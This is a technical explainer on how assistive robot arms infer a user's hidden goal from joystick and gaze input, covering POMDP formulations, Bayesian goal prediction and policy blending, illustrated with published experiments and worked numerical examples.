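# Inferring a person's hidden goal during shared control: POMDP models and hindsight optimisation

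## What is the problem of helping someone whose goal is hidden?

In shared control, a person and an autonomous system jointly determine what a robot does. Researchers often call this "shared autonomy". It lies between direct teleoperation, in which the person steers the robot remotely without assistance, and full autonomy, in which the person does not steer. Engineers have used it in surgical robots, powered wheelchairs and remotely operated machines, and much of the research concerns robot arms for people who have little use of their own arms.

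Suppose a person is using a two-axis joystick to steer a robot arm towards a cup on a table, where there is also a canteen and a block. The arm's controller receives the position of every object from a camera, along with every push on the joystick, but it isn't given the person's choice of object. This example combines details from two experiments in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017). The three objects come from a grasping experiment, and the joystick comes from one in which people steered a fork towards bites of food.

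### Why people share control

To grasp the cup, the robot's hand has to be in the right place and turned the right way. Position and orientation have three dimensions each, and opening and closing the fingers adds a seventh. The joystick controls only two at a time, so the arm's movements are usually divided into control modes. In one mode the stick slides the hand across the table, in another it raises the hand or turns it, and the person presses a button to switch modes. Three modes of two dimensions each cover position and orientation. The person slides the hand towards the cup, presses the button, lowers the hand, presses again, turns the wrist, and then finds that the hand is two centimetres too far to the right and has to go back to the first mode.

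Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, interviewed three people who used a wheelchair-type arm, the Kinova JACO, at home every day. All three had trouble with the modes. Eating took so many separate movements that they often gave up and left it to a caregiver, and they had to concentrate to remember which mode the arm was in. The researchers then timed six able-bodied volunteers who dialled 911, poured water from a pitcher and unscrewed a jar with a similar arm. The volunteers spent 17.4% of the time changing modes, during which the arm stood still. The sample was small and all six were beginners, but they did not get significantly faster at switching over half an hour and more than a hundred switches, and one of the daily users had the same complaint after three years. The volunteers' joystick also had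 a third axis, a twist, which many users do not have. People with severe impairments often steer with a chin or head joystick, which *Robot Trajectron V3* (2026) describes as noisy and low-bandwidth.

Software can help by taking over just the switching. In *LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a large language model predicted which movements the stick should control at each stage of a task. The ten participants needed fewer manual switches but still had to control every movement themselves. A controller that helps with the movement itself, by carrying the hand part of the way or turning the wrist in advance, needs some idea of where the movement should end.

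When a robot arm can grasp a cup unaided, the user only has to name the cup. Herlant and colleagues note that interfaces of this kind, which reduce the person to choosing from a list of goals, are easy to operate but often leave people less satisfied. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) give a similar reason for sharing control in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, where they write that full autonomy reduces the user's workload but can also reduce their agency and trust. Shared control can have some of the same drawbacks. *Assistron* (2026) tested a system that combines joystick input with a neural network trained to turn images and instructions into robot motion. Participants reported much less mental and physical effort than with the joystick alone, but they trusted the system less and rated it lower on doing what they wanted.

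### Why the robot does not simply ask

One of the two reasons Javdani and colleagues give for not making people state their goals is that goals often form a continuum. A person setting down a cup has a spot on the table in mind, and a person cutting food has a bite size in mind, but neither the spot nor the size has a name they could say. Even when goals do have names, there may be too many to list. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, point out that the things someone might want in a kitchen are potentially infinite, from opening the oven to putting the sponge in the microwave.

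The continuum argument is strong for placing a cup but weak for choosing one, because three objects on a table are easy to name. In the feeding experiment, Javdani and colleagues had participants say aloud which of three bites they wanted in order to score the trial afterwards, but the assistance did not use the answer.

Their other reason, based on earlier studies, is that explicit communication can make collaboration worse. More recent evidence supports this in part. In *Grip-that-there* (Mahadevan, Sousa and colleagues, 2021), 16 people stacked blocks with a robot in virtual reality. Sometimes the person assigned blocks to the robot, by voice or menu for instance, and sometimes the robot chose for itself from cues such as where the person was looking. Letting the robot choose helped the two work efficiently in parallel, but the researchers still recommended adding explicit commands to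 give people finer control.

In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026), 32 participants made spoken requests to robots that understood either correctly or incorrectly, and that either confirmed their understanding aloud or just acted. Participants found a silent robot the least effort when it had understood correctly, but when it had not, they had to notice and repair the mistake themselves. They valued spoken confirmation in tasks where a mistake would have serious consequences. Nobody in these two experiments steered an arm by joystick, so the results apply only loosely to shared control, but they make it hard to argue that asking is bad in general. One can still make the more modest argument that the person is already pushing the joystick, so whatever the pushes reveal about the goal takes no extra effort from them.

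### The problem when the goal is known

The problem is easier when the person has announced that they want the cup. This version has the following components, in the notation of Javdani and colleagues.

| Term | Symbol | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | $x$ | The position and orientation of the robot's hand (the objects stand still) |
| User input | $u$ | The push on the joystick, read as a velocity for the hand |
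| Robot action | $a$ | The velocity that the controller adds |
| Goal | $g$ | The cup |
| Cost | $C_g(x,u,a)$ | The price of one moment in state $x$, with input $u$ and action $a$, when the goal is $g$ |

In each cycle, the person pushes first, and the controller reads the push before choosing its own action. The robot hand then moves at the sum of the person's and the controller's velocities. Javdani and colleagues' system repeated this cycle 50 times a second.

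The designer defines good help with a cost function. Javdani and colleagues used a simple one that assigns a constant cost to every moment the hand is far from its destination, falling linearly to zero as the hand gets close. People care about other things too. In a second study, Herlant and colleagues had volunteers drive a simulated robot around obstacles on a screen, with one mode for vertical movement and another for horizontal. On a map with a diagonal tunnel, nearly everyone took the tunnel, which was the shortest route. When each mode change caused a one-second delay, some began to take a longer route because the tunnel required more changes, so a cost function that measured only distance would have misdescribed their behaviour.

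A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The robot's policy $\pi$ gives an action for each state and user input. Its cost-to-go, also called its value function, is the total cost to expect from a given state onwards:

$$V_g^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t C_g(x_t, u_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; x_0 = x\right]$$

The sum runs over the cycles until the hand reaches the goal. It is an expectation because the person's pushes, or the arm's response to them, may be partly unpredictable. $V_g(x)$, without the $\pi$, is the cost-to-go of the best available policy.

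Suppose each cycle costs 1, and the best policy would take 100 cycles to move the hand from its current position to the cup, or 150 to move it to the canteen. Then $V_{\text{cup}}$ is 100 and $V_{\text{canteen}}$ is 150. Moving straight at the cup for one cycle reduces $V_{\text{cup}}$ to 99, and the function is lowest at the cup itself. Once the controller has this function, it only needs to take the available action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and expected cost-to-go afterwards.

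This easy version is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) What happens next depends only on the present state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in, though it may be very unsure what its actions will do. In this MDP, the person is part of the controller's environment, and their policy gives the probability of each push on the stick in each state for someone who wants the cup.

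### The problem when the goal is hidden

Without the announcement, the controller cannot tell whether the landscape for the canteen, the block or the cup applies. Javdani and colleagues handle this by making the goal part of the state. The full state is the pair $s = (x, g)$, and the controller observes $x$ but not $g$. The goal stays the same throughout the task, whatever the arm does.

An MDP in which the agent cannot observe the whole state is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its definition adds a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each one. Kaelbling and colleagues introduce the idea with a robot that is lost in an office building, where one corridor looks much like another. The controller at the table, by assumption, has the exact position of the hand and the objects, reads every push on the joystick, and lacks only the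 person's goal. This restricted kind of POMDP is known as a hidden-goal MDP. The assumption is an idealisation, since a real camera can mistake a cup for a canteen, but it limits the uncertainty to the person's goal.

In this model, the pushes on the stick move the hand. They are also observations that the controller can use to learn about $g$, because someone who wants the cup tends to push differently from someone who wants the canteen.

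The controller represents what it has learned so far as a belief, which gives a probability for each possible goal, such as 0.5 for the cup, 0.3 for the canteen and 0.2 for the block. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief is a complete summary of the past, so no further detail about earlier actions and observations would help the agent do better. The controller can therefore discard its record of the joystick and keep three numbers. Its policy now has to give an action for each combination of belief, hand position and push. The cost-to-go also becomes a function of the belief. It is the total cost to expect given the current probabilities, taking into account that they will change as more pushes arrive.

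A single goal, such as the cup, can give the hand many possible destinations, because the arm can grasp the cup in many ways by its rim, handle or sides. Each of these grasp poses is a target, and a goal may have many targets. A ball that Javdani and colleagues use as an illustration has 16. The person who wants the cup may not care which target the hand reaches.

The person also cannot see the robot's belief about their goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a user who wants a tissue and keeps working the joystick after the robot has correctly inferred this, because the user cannot tell that it has. The POMDP leaves this out, since Javdani and colleagues assume that people choose their inputs based on the state of the world and their own goal, as though the robot were not helping.

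The same problem arises when the person and the helper act separately instead of jointly controlling one robot arm. In another of their experiments, a person wrapped gift boxes while a robot stamped them. The robot had to work out which box the person would reach for next so that it could start on a different one and stay out of the way. Outside robotics, Fern and Tadepalli studied software assistants that suggest actions to a user, who accepts or rejects each one. In both cases the person's goal is hidden, and their actions are the evidence for it.

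### Two decisions

Kaelbling and colleagues divide the control of a POMDP into two parts. A state estimator updates the belief after each new observation, and a policy maps the belief to an action. For the arm at the table, the estimator computes what the person probably wants, and the policy determines how the arm responds. Fu and colleagues make the same division, and add that someone or something must first list the goals that the probabilities cover.

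Even a good estimate of the person's goal does not make it trivial to decide how to help. Javdani and colleagues show this with a small example in which two objects are equally likely to be the goal. If the hand is some way back from both, moving forward brings it closer to either one. If it is exactly between them, moving towards one takes it away from the other. The useful actions differ between the two positions even though the belief is the same. The policy also cannot safely treat the most likely goal as certain, because it would then act the same way whether the probability that the cup is the goal was 0.4 or 0.95.

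With a belief of 0.4 for the cup, 0.35 for the canteen and 0.25 for the block, the controller can act, wait or ask. If it acts, it adds some movement of its own while the goal is still unclear. If it waits, it leaves the arm to the person until further pushes on the stick have shifted the belief. If it asks, it either puts a question on a screen or makes a movement chosen for what the person's response will reveal. A POMDP treats asking as an action like any other. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that every action both changes the world and yields information, and that the agent should weigh the two together. A question about the cup takes the person a few seconds to answer, and someone who wanted the canteen will pull sharply on the stick if the arm moves unprompted towards the cup.

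## How can a robot infer a goal from a person's movements?

To calculate how much a push on the joystick reveals about a person's goal, the controller needs a model of how people steer toward a particular goal. Much shared-control research uses a model that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) presented in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they used it to predict taxi drivers' routes.

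### Updating the belief

Bayes' rule turns such a model into probabilities for the goals. After each push $u_t$, made when the hand is in state $x_t$, the new belief is

$$P(g \mid u_0,\dots,u_t) = \frac{p(u_t \mid x_t, g)\; P(g \mid u_0,\dots,u_{t-1})}{\sum_{g'} p(u_t \mid x_t, g')\; P(g' \mid u_0,\dots,u_{t-1})}$$

The numerator multiplies the old probability of a goal by the probability that someone with that goal would push this way. The denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, a robot might start with probabilities of 0.5 for the cup, 0.3 for the canteen and 0.2 for the block. The person then makes a push that 10% of people who wanted the cup would make, 20% of those who wanted the canteen and 40% of those who wanted the block. The products are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08, which rescale to 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, so the block goes from the least likely goal to the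 most likely.

The prior is the set of probabilities given to the goals before any push. It matters most when the movement fits several goals equally well. In one of Ziebart and colleagues' examples, a taxi could be going to any of five destinations and has so far driven west. That is a very inefficient way to reach the three eastern destinations, so their probabilities drop sharply. The relative probabilities of the other two depend mainly on how often drivers had gone to each in the past.

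### The noisily optimal user

The percentages in the example have to come from somewhere. A designer could assume that people always take the cheapest path to their goal, but then a single wobble would give the true goal a probability of zero, and no later evidence could raise it again because Bayes' rule only multiplies. The usual assumption is that people are noisily optimal. For someone with goal $g$, the probability of a whole path $\xi$ falls exponentially with its total cost:

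$$p(\xi \mid g) = \frac{\exp(-C_g(\xi))}{Z_g}$$

Each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. The normalising constant $Z_g$ is the sum of $\exp(-C_g(\xi))$ over every possible path to the goal, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The exponential comes from the problem of learning costs from behaviour, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning and control engineers call inverse optimal control. Ziebart and colleagues had recordings of 25 drivers over 12 weeks, and wanted a distribution over routes that matched the recordings' averages, such as miles of motorway and number of sharp left turns. Many distributions match these averages, so they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those the averages require. This is the exponential distribution, and it gives routes with equal costs equal probabilities.

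This argument supports being noncommittal, but it doesn't establish that people steer this way. The taxi data gave the model moderate support. On 7,403 trips the researchers held back, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, against 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart and colleagues used the same approach on people walking to unknown destinations. *Probabilistic Pointing Target Prediction via Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell, 2012) applies a related one to computer users moving a cursor.

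Bayes' rule needs the probability of a single push, while the model gives probabilities for whole paths. The link between them is a version of the cost-to-go, written here with a tilde:

$$\tilde Q_g(x,u) = C_g(x,u) + \tilde V_g(x')$$

$$\tilde V_g(x) = -\log \sum_u \exp(-\tilde Q_g(x,u))$$

$$p(u \mid x, g) = \exp(\tilde V_g(x) - \tilde Q_g(x,u))$$

Here $x'$ is the state that the push leads to, and the robot's action is missing because the model treats the person as steering alone. $\tilde Q_g$ is the cost of making this push now plus the cost-to-go afterwards. The second line is a soft minimum. For two options that cost 3 and 10, the ordinary minimum is 3 and the soft minimum is 2.999. If both options cost 3, the soft minimum drops to 2.31, and the third line gives each option a probability of one half. The calculation starts at the goal, where the cost-to-go is zero, and works backwards.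 It also gives the normalising constant without listing the paths, because $\exp(-\tilde V_g(x))$ equals the sum over all paths from $x$ to the goal.

Some systems use the ordinary minimum in the recursion instead of the soft minimum, which is simpler but distorts the probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. The soft minimum gives each route a probability of one third. With the ordinary minimum, the driver is equally likely to choose either opening stretch, so the separate route gets 50% and the two that share a stretch get 25% each.

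The controller uses the difference between $\tilde Q_g$ and $\tilde V_g$ as evidence. This difference measures how much worse the push is than someone with goal $g$ could be expected to do. In the earlier example, the cup was 100 cycles away and the canteen 150. A push straight at the cup takes one cycle and leaves 99, so it wastes nothing if the cup is the goal. If the same push leaves the canteen 150.5 cycles away, it wastes 1.5 cycles for someone who wants the canteen. (The soft minimum changes these figures slightly.) The controller compares 0 with 1.5, so the canteen's greater distance does not itself make it a less likely goal.

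Now suppose that only the cup and the block are on the table, that they start out equally likely, and that each push costs 1 unit more for someone who wants the cup than for someone who wants the block. Suppose also that the normalising constants are the same for both goals, so that they cancel. After $n$ pushes,

$$P(\text{block}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-n}}$$

which is 0.73 after one push and 0.95 after three.

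These figures depend on the scale of the costs. If the designer doubles every cost, the lowest-cost path to each object stays the same, but the probability of the block after one push rises from 0.73 to 0.88. The scale is therefore an assumption about how carefully the person steers. The update also treats the pushes as independent given the goal and the state. A controller that reads the stick 50 times a second will count a push held for half a second as 25 separate pieces of evidence, although the person made only one decision. Unless the cost per cycle is small, the belief will approach certainty faster than it should.

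### Too many paths to add up

The recursion has to compute a value for every state. That is feasible for a road map, even Pittsburgh's, which has more than 300,000 road segments. But a robot hand's position and orientation vary continuously in six dimensions, and a grid with 100 steps in each would have a trillion cells. Without a grid, the normalising constant is an integral over all the paths the hand could follow, and for most cost functions no formula gives its value.

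Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, get round this with Laplace's method, which relies on the fact that paths close to the cheapest one contribute most of the integral. A motion planner first finds the cheapest path $\xi^*$. The next step is to approximate the cost of nearby paths by a second-order Taylor expansion. The first-order term vanishes, because $\xi^*$ is a minimum and the cost is flat there, so what remains is the cost of $\xi^*$ plus a quadratic term that grows as a path strays from it. The exponential of a negative quadratic is a bell curve, and the area under a bell curve has a known formula:

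$$\int \exp(-C(\xi))\,d\xi \;\approx\; \exp(-C(\xi^*))\,\sqrt{\frac{(2\pi)^k}{|H|}}$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost at $\xi^*$, which measures how steeply the cost rises around the best path, and $k$ is the number of variables that describe a path. The approximation replaces an intractable integral with one planning problem and one determinant.

The probability of the movement so far requires two such integrals. If the hand has gone from a start $S$ to its current position $U$, one integral covers all the ways of continuing from $U$ to the goal and the other all the ways of getting there from $S$. When the cost is quadratic, $H$ is constant and drops out of the comparison between goals, which leaves

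$$P(\xi_{S\to U} \mid g) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\big[\,C_g(\xi_{S\to U}) + C_g(\xi^*_{U\to g}) - C_g(\xi^*_{S\to g})\,\big]\Big)$$

The bracket contains the cost of the movement so far, plus the lowest possible cost of reaching $g$ from the current position, minus the lowest possible cost of reaching $g$ from the start. This is the size of the detour the person has made if $g$ is their goal.

The approximation can fail when the good paths form separate groups. If the hand can pass an obstacle on either side, a bell curve around the best path on the left misses the paths on the right. In *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation*, Monfort, Liu and Ziebart (2015) instead restrict the model to quadratic costs and linear dynamics, which keeps the calculation efficient in many dimensions. They use it to predict where a moving human hand will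 end up.

### Where the hand is and where it came from

A much simpler predictor picks the object closest to the hand. Dragan and Srinivasa call this "amnesic" prediction because it ignores how the hand got there.

Suppose the cup stands 60 cm straight ahead of the starting point, and the block 30 cm ahead and 20 cm to the left. The person has moved the hand 30 cm straight ahead. The block is now 20 cm away and the cup 30 cm, so a predictor that uses only the hand's current position picks the block. If cost is distance, this movement is no detour for someone who wanted the cup, but it is a 14 cm detour for someone who wanted the block, which is 36 cm from the start directly and 50 cm by this route. At one unit of cost for every 10 cm, the cup has a probability of 0.80.

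Dragan and Srinivasa compared the path-based and position-only predictors on recordings of eight students who steered a robot arm by moving their own bodies in front of a camera. In every recording, the student had to grasp the farther of two objects within reach. The researchers ran both predictors at every point of each recording and measured how much of the time each one identified the right object. The path-based predictor was right for significantly more of the time, and the effect was very large ($F(1,112) = 1020.95$). In one recording, the position-only predictor switched to the right object only at the very end.

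Much of that gap comes from the design of the experiment, since a rule that picks the nearest object will do badly when the goal is always the farther one. The researchers acknowledge this and estimate that the position-only success rate should be almost 0.5 higher on average, but write that the path-based method would still do better. The experiment used only two objects, and they expect prediction to get harder with more. The recordings came from a comparison of timid and aggressive assistance, and prediction was easier with timid assistance because people steered less precisely when the assistance was aggressive.

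The path-based predictor in this test was also cruder than the theory behind it. It used the same cost function for both objects, so the cost of the movement so far was the same for both and cancelled out. The prediction therefore depended only on the hand's starting point and current position, not on the path between them.

Dragan and Srinivasa then looked for failures by keeping the recorded movements but moving the object the person had not wanted. One failure occurs when both objects lie on the same line from the hand's starting point, for example with the block 30 cm straight ahead and the cup 60 cm ahead. A person who moves along that line makes no detour for either object, so the two stay equally likely until the hand reaches the block.

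Small errors make this worse. If the hand has gone 25 cm forward but drifted 2 cm to the side, the detour is 0.47 cm for the block and 0.14 cm for the cup, because the hand has less distance left to correct the drift before it reaches the block. The predictor therefore switches to the cup. At one unit per 10 cm, the probabilities are 0.51 for the cup and 0.49 for the block, so a controller that uses the whole belief is barely affected, while one that keeps only the most probable goal now heads for the cup because of a small drift. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest a prior that favours the nearer of two aligned goals. They add that people make the same mistake in crowded rooms, where they intercept someone walking towards a friend at the back because they think they themselves are the destination.

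In other altered scenes, the predictor wrongly favoured the rightmost object because people did not take the short paths that the cost function assumed. Some moved the arm one joint at a time.

### The robot's own movement is not evidence

The path formula assumes that the person produced the path. In shared control, the robot produces part of it.

Suppose a stray push on the stick has given the cup a probability of 0.6 and the block 0.4. The robot starts towards the cup, and the person lets go of the stick to see what happens. If the predictor scores the movement of the robot's hand, it counts every cycle of the robot's own motion as a step by someone who wants the cup. If each step is about 2.7 times as likely for someone who wants the cup as for someone who wants the block, three cycles raise the cup's probability from 0.6 to 0.97, even though the person has done nothing since letting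 go.

The remedy is to score only the person's inputs. In each cycle, the predictor takes the hand's position as given, however it got there, and calculates how likely the person's current push would be for each goal. Aronson and Admoni (2022) describe the system of Javdani and colleagues this way in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*. The belief in goal $g$ is then a product of terms $\exp(\tilde V_g(x_t) - \tilde Q_g(x_t,u_t))$, one for each push.

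When the person steers alone, this product equals the path formula. The cost-to-go at the end of each push is also the cost-to-go at the start of the next, so the intermediate values cancel. When the robot adds its own movement between pushes, they no longer cancel. The difference is exactly the progress the robot made, which the product does not count.

The robot also needs a rule for updating its belief when the person isn't pushing the stick. The formula above treats no push as one of the possible inputs, with a probability that depends on where the hand is, so the belief can drift while the person does nothing and the robot moves the hand. The HARMONIC data set, which contains recordings of people steering a robot arm, uses a different score. Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni explain in *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation* that this score compares the cost of each push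 with the cost of not pushing, so an idle stick leaves the belief unchanged wherever the hand is. This discards some information, since a person may let go because the robot is already doing what they want.

### Many ways to grasp one cup

So far each goal has had a single destination, but a cup has many targets, and the person needs to reach only one of them. Averaging the targets' costs would wrongly raise the cost of the whole cup when it has a distant target that the person will never use. Treating every target as a separate goal with an equal prior would wrongly favour objects with more targets. A ball with 16 possible grasps would start with a probability of 0.94 against an object with only one, before the person had touched the stick.

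Javdani and colleagues combine the targets $\kappa$ of a goal with the same soft minimum:

$$\tilde V_g(x) = -\log \sum_{\kappa \in g} \exp(-\tilde V_\kappa(x))$$

The formula follows from the path model. Every path to the cup ends at one of its targets, such as the handle or the rim, so the sum over all paths to the cup is the total of the sums for each target. If the handle has a cost-to-go of 3 and the rim has 4, the cup has 2.69, a little less than the lower of the two. $\tilde Q_g$ combines in the same way.

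The probability of a push is a weighted average of its probabilities for each target, with more weight on targets that are easier to reach from the current position. A push towards the handle is therefore likely when the person wants the cup, even if it would be an odd way to reach the rim. Having 16 targets does not by itself make the ball a more likely goal, because the extra targets lower $\tilde V_g$ and $\tilde Q_g$ together.

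### Gaze as a second source of evidence

A person's joystick input sometimes carries no information about the goal. Aronson and Admoni describe a robot that has to reach one of two points, one up and to the right and the other down and to the right. At first, the only useful movement is to the right, so the input doesn't distinguish the goals, but the robot doesn't need it to. Near the end, the person has to steer up or down, which reveals the goal just when the robot needs it. The problem comes in between, when the person may still be pushing right although a robot that knew the goal could already move diagonally.

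Such gaps are small for a noisily optimal user who can choose inputs freely. Aronson and Admoni prove that the more the best action matters, the more likely the person is to give the input that identifies it. If there are nine possible inputs and each of the other eight costs at least 5 units more than the best one, the person chooses a worse input at most 5% of the time. With a difference of at least 10 units, this falls to at most 0.04%.

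Control modes undermine this result. A person whose joystick currently controls only forward movement and tilt cannot show a preference for left or right. The robot can move along all its axes at once, so it could use information that the interface prevents the person from giving.

A robot may be able to infer a person's goal from where they look. The review *Gaze-based intention estimation* describes eye movements as strongly anticipating the individual steps of a task, and Aronson and Admoni cite a finding that people making a sandwich looked at the target in 87% of their reaching movements. A model by Huang and colleagues used gaze alone to identify people's requests with 76% accuracy. They later built a robot that acted on such predictions. It reached objects 2.5 seconds earlier than a robot that waited for the request, according to *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action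 Framework using Augmented Reality* (2022).

People look around differently when they steer a robot arm. In the HARMONIC recordings, participants used a joystick with modes to spear one of three marshmallows. They mostly watched the robot, and only 16% of their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one thing) were on a marshmallow. Aronson and colleagues tested three predictors on 64 of these trials, all completed without assistance. The first counted the fixations on each marshmallow. The second used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences, to account for the order of fixations, including those on the robot. The third applied the noisily optimal user model to the joystick input.

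| Predictor | Correct at the end of the trial | Median point at which a correct guess became stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of fixations | 67% | 8.6% of the way through |
| Number of fixations | 58% | 32% |
| Joystick | 53% | 45% |

The joystick timings come from only nine trials, because the researchers excluded trials in which a predictor was wrong at the end or happened to start with the right answer, so the accuracy figures are more informative. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Even with the complete recording of a successful trial, the joystick model picked the right marshmallow only about half the time, which is a poor result for the standard method. The gaze result is also limited, because accuracy fell to 59% when the models had to predict for people whose data they had not trained on.

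Gaze tended to be either very informative or useless. In 10% of trials the person never looked at a marshmallow. But gaze and the joystick did not especially tend to fail in the same trials, which is a reason to combine them. If the two are independent given the goal, and the prior is uniform, the controller can multiply the probabilities they give for each goal and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. For example, a joystick probability of 0.73 for the block and a gaze probability of 0.8 combine to 0.92.

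Aronson and Admoni tested this on a working robot. Twelve people, watching from home by video link, used a joystick with different control modes to grasp one of two cups in a laboratory. The robot's hand started midway between the cups, whose handles pointed in different directions, so if the robot had correctly inferred the goal, it could save time by moving sideways and turning early. The robot based its assistance on joystick input, gaze or both. Most participants did not notice that it was responding to their eyes.

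When the robot used both gaze and the joystick, gaze gave a prediction within the first 20 seconds in 21 of 47 trials. Those trials were shorter than the ones with the joystick alone, and participants pushed the stick for a smaller share of the time. This comparison selects trials after the fact, so people who looked at their cup early may have been quicker for other reasons. But the robot's movements make the researchers' explanation more plausible, because sideways help began earlier in those trials. Help with moving forward, which both cups required, was the same as with the joystick alone.

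Across all trials, adding gaze did not improve on the joystick alone, and gaze alone was clearly slower than the joystick with or without gaze. In 35% of trials, people never looked at a cup. Wrong guesses were worse than missing ones. If someone glanced at the wrong cup, the robot moved towards it. The person then watched the robot's hand and the wrong cup to avoid a collision, and the predictor counted those looks as further evidence for the wrong cup. One participant described it as "like trying to hold onto a slimy eel", and some gave up and took the cup the robot had chosen.

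Scoring only the person's behaviour does not prevent this version of the self-confirmation error, because the looks are the person's own behaviour even though the robot's mistake caused them. Gaze is also ambiguous, since a person may look at an object because it is their goal or because it is in the way. Aronson and Admoni suggest using gaze only for the initial guess and dropping it as soon as the joystick input begins to distinguish between the goals.

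## What does a robot do if it waits until it is confident?

Many shared-control systems use the belief only to pick the most probable goal, then help with that goal alone. This approach is called predict-then-act. In the simplest version, the arm follows the joystick until the probability of one goal passes a threshold, such as 0.8, and then moves to that goal on its own. Because a sudden change of control can disorient people, many designers instead mix the person's command with the robot's and give the robot's more weight as confidence rises. Dragan and Srinivasa named this method policy blending in their 2012 paper and argued that many earlier systems were versions of it.

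### Mixing two commands

In policy blending, the robot executes

$$(1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha P$$

where $U$ is the person's command and $P$ is the command that would take the hand towards the predicted goal. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and the rule that sets it is the arbitration function. If $\alpha$ is always 0 the result is direct teleoperation, and if it is always 1 the result is full autonomy. The formula is equivalent to $U + \alpha(P-U)$, so it fits the model in which the controller adds a velocity to the person's. The added velocity is a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between the two commands.

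Dragan and Srinivasa propose that $\alpha$ should depend on how good the prediction is. One of their measures of confidence is

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the hand is from the predicted goal, and confidence is zero whenever the hand is farther away than $D$. The idea is that an object becomes more likely to be the goal as the hand gets closer to it.

Suppose $D$ is 40 cm and $\alpha$ is equal to $c$. The person pushes straight ahead at 10 cm per second. The robot's command has the same speed but points diagonally towards the cup, at 6 cm per second to the left and 8 ahead. When the cup is 50 cm away, $c$ is 0 and the arm follows the stick. At 30 cm, $c$ is 0.25, and the same two commands combine to give 1.5 cm per second to the left and 9.5 ahead. At 10 cm, $c$ is 0.75 and the arm moves at 4.5 to the left and 8.5 ahead.

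Like position-only prediction, this measure can be wrong when the hand passes close to the block on its way to the cup. Dragan and Srinivasa also suggest using the probability of the predicted goal. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) uses the difference in probability between the two most probable goals, which is only 0.02 when the cup has 0.51 and the block 0.49. *BlenDAgger* (2026), in which a person corrects a robot that is learning a task, gives the person more control when their commands point in different directions, the robot is in an unfamiliar situation, or the person pushes hard. It also smooths changes in $\alpha$ over time so that the person can react to them.

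Several older methods are special cases of the formula. In a takeover, the arbitration function jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, for example when the hand is close enough for the robot to finish the grasp. A virtual fixture keeps the hand near a preset path. Here $P$ is the person's command without the part that leaves the path, and $\alpha$ is the fixture's stiffness. If the path runs straight ahead and the person commands 3 cm per second sideways and 4 cm per second forward, a fixture with $\alpha = 0.5$ halves the sideways speed to 1.5 cm per second and leaves the forward speed unchanged.

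Two opposite commands can also cancel out. If the person pushes left, the robot commands an equally fast move to the right, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the arm stands still. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that some other push will always free it, except in contrived cases such as a robot that opposes every possible push with exactly the weight needed to cancel it. However, that push may not move the arm where the person wants. When $\alpha$ is 1, the person can redirect the arm only by changing the robot's prediction.

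Policy blending is still common. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, reviewed 195 papers published from 2020 to 2024 and counted 32 that blended inputs. Only optimisation was more common, with 41. Belsare and colleagues blend the person's command with one for the single most likely goal, and *SAPS* (2026) blends the command with the output of a large pretrained network like the one in *Assistron*.

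### Timid and aggressive help

The eight students whose recordings Dragan and Srinivasa used to compare predictors were taking part in an experiment on how readily the robot should take control. They always had to grasp the farther of two objects, and the experiment varied three things:

| Factor | Versions |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Easy, with the object within comfortable reach, or hard, with the object at the limit of what the interface could reach |
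| Prediction | Right, because the researchers told the robot the goal, or wrong, because the robot assumed the nearer object until the person's input came closer to the other one |
| Help | Timid, with $\alpha$ rising with confidence to a maximum below 1, or aggressive, with the robot taking over once confidence passed a threshold |

Every student did all eight combinations. A task took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and a wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds. Tasks took 19.4 seconds longer on average with aggressive help than with timid help, but the robot was wrong half the time. When the prediction was right, aggressive help was faster for every student on hard tasks and took about the same time as timid help on easy ones. Timid help was faster whenever the prediction was wrong.

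From these results, Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help would be more efficient if the robot was wrong in less than 16% of cases. This break-even rate means that one wrong takeover loses about as much time as five correct ones save. If the robot's probabilities are accurate, it could keep its error rate below 16% by waiting until its predicted goal has a probability of at least 0.84. But a later takeover saves less time, so the break-even rate would change.

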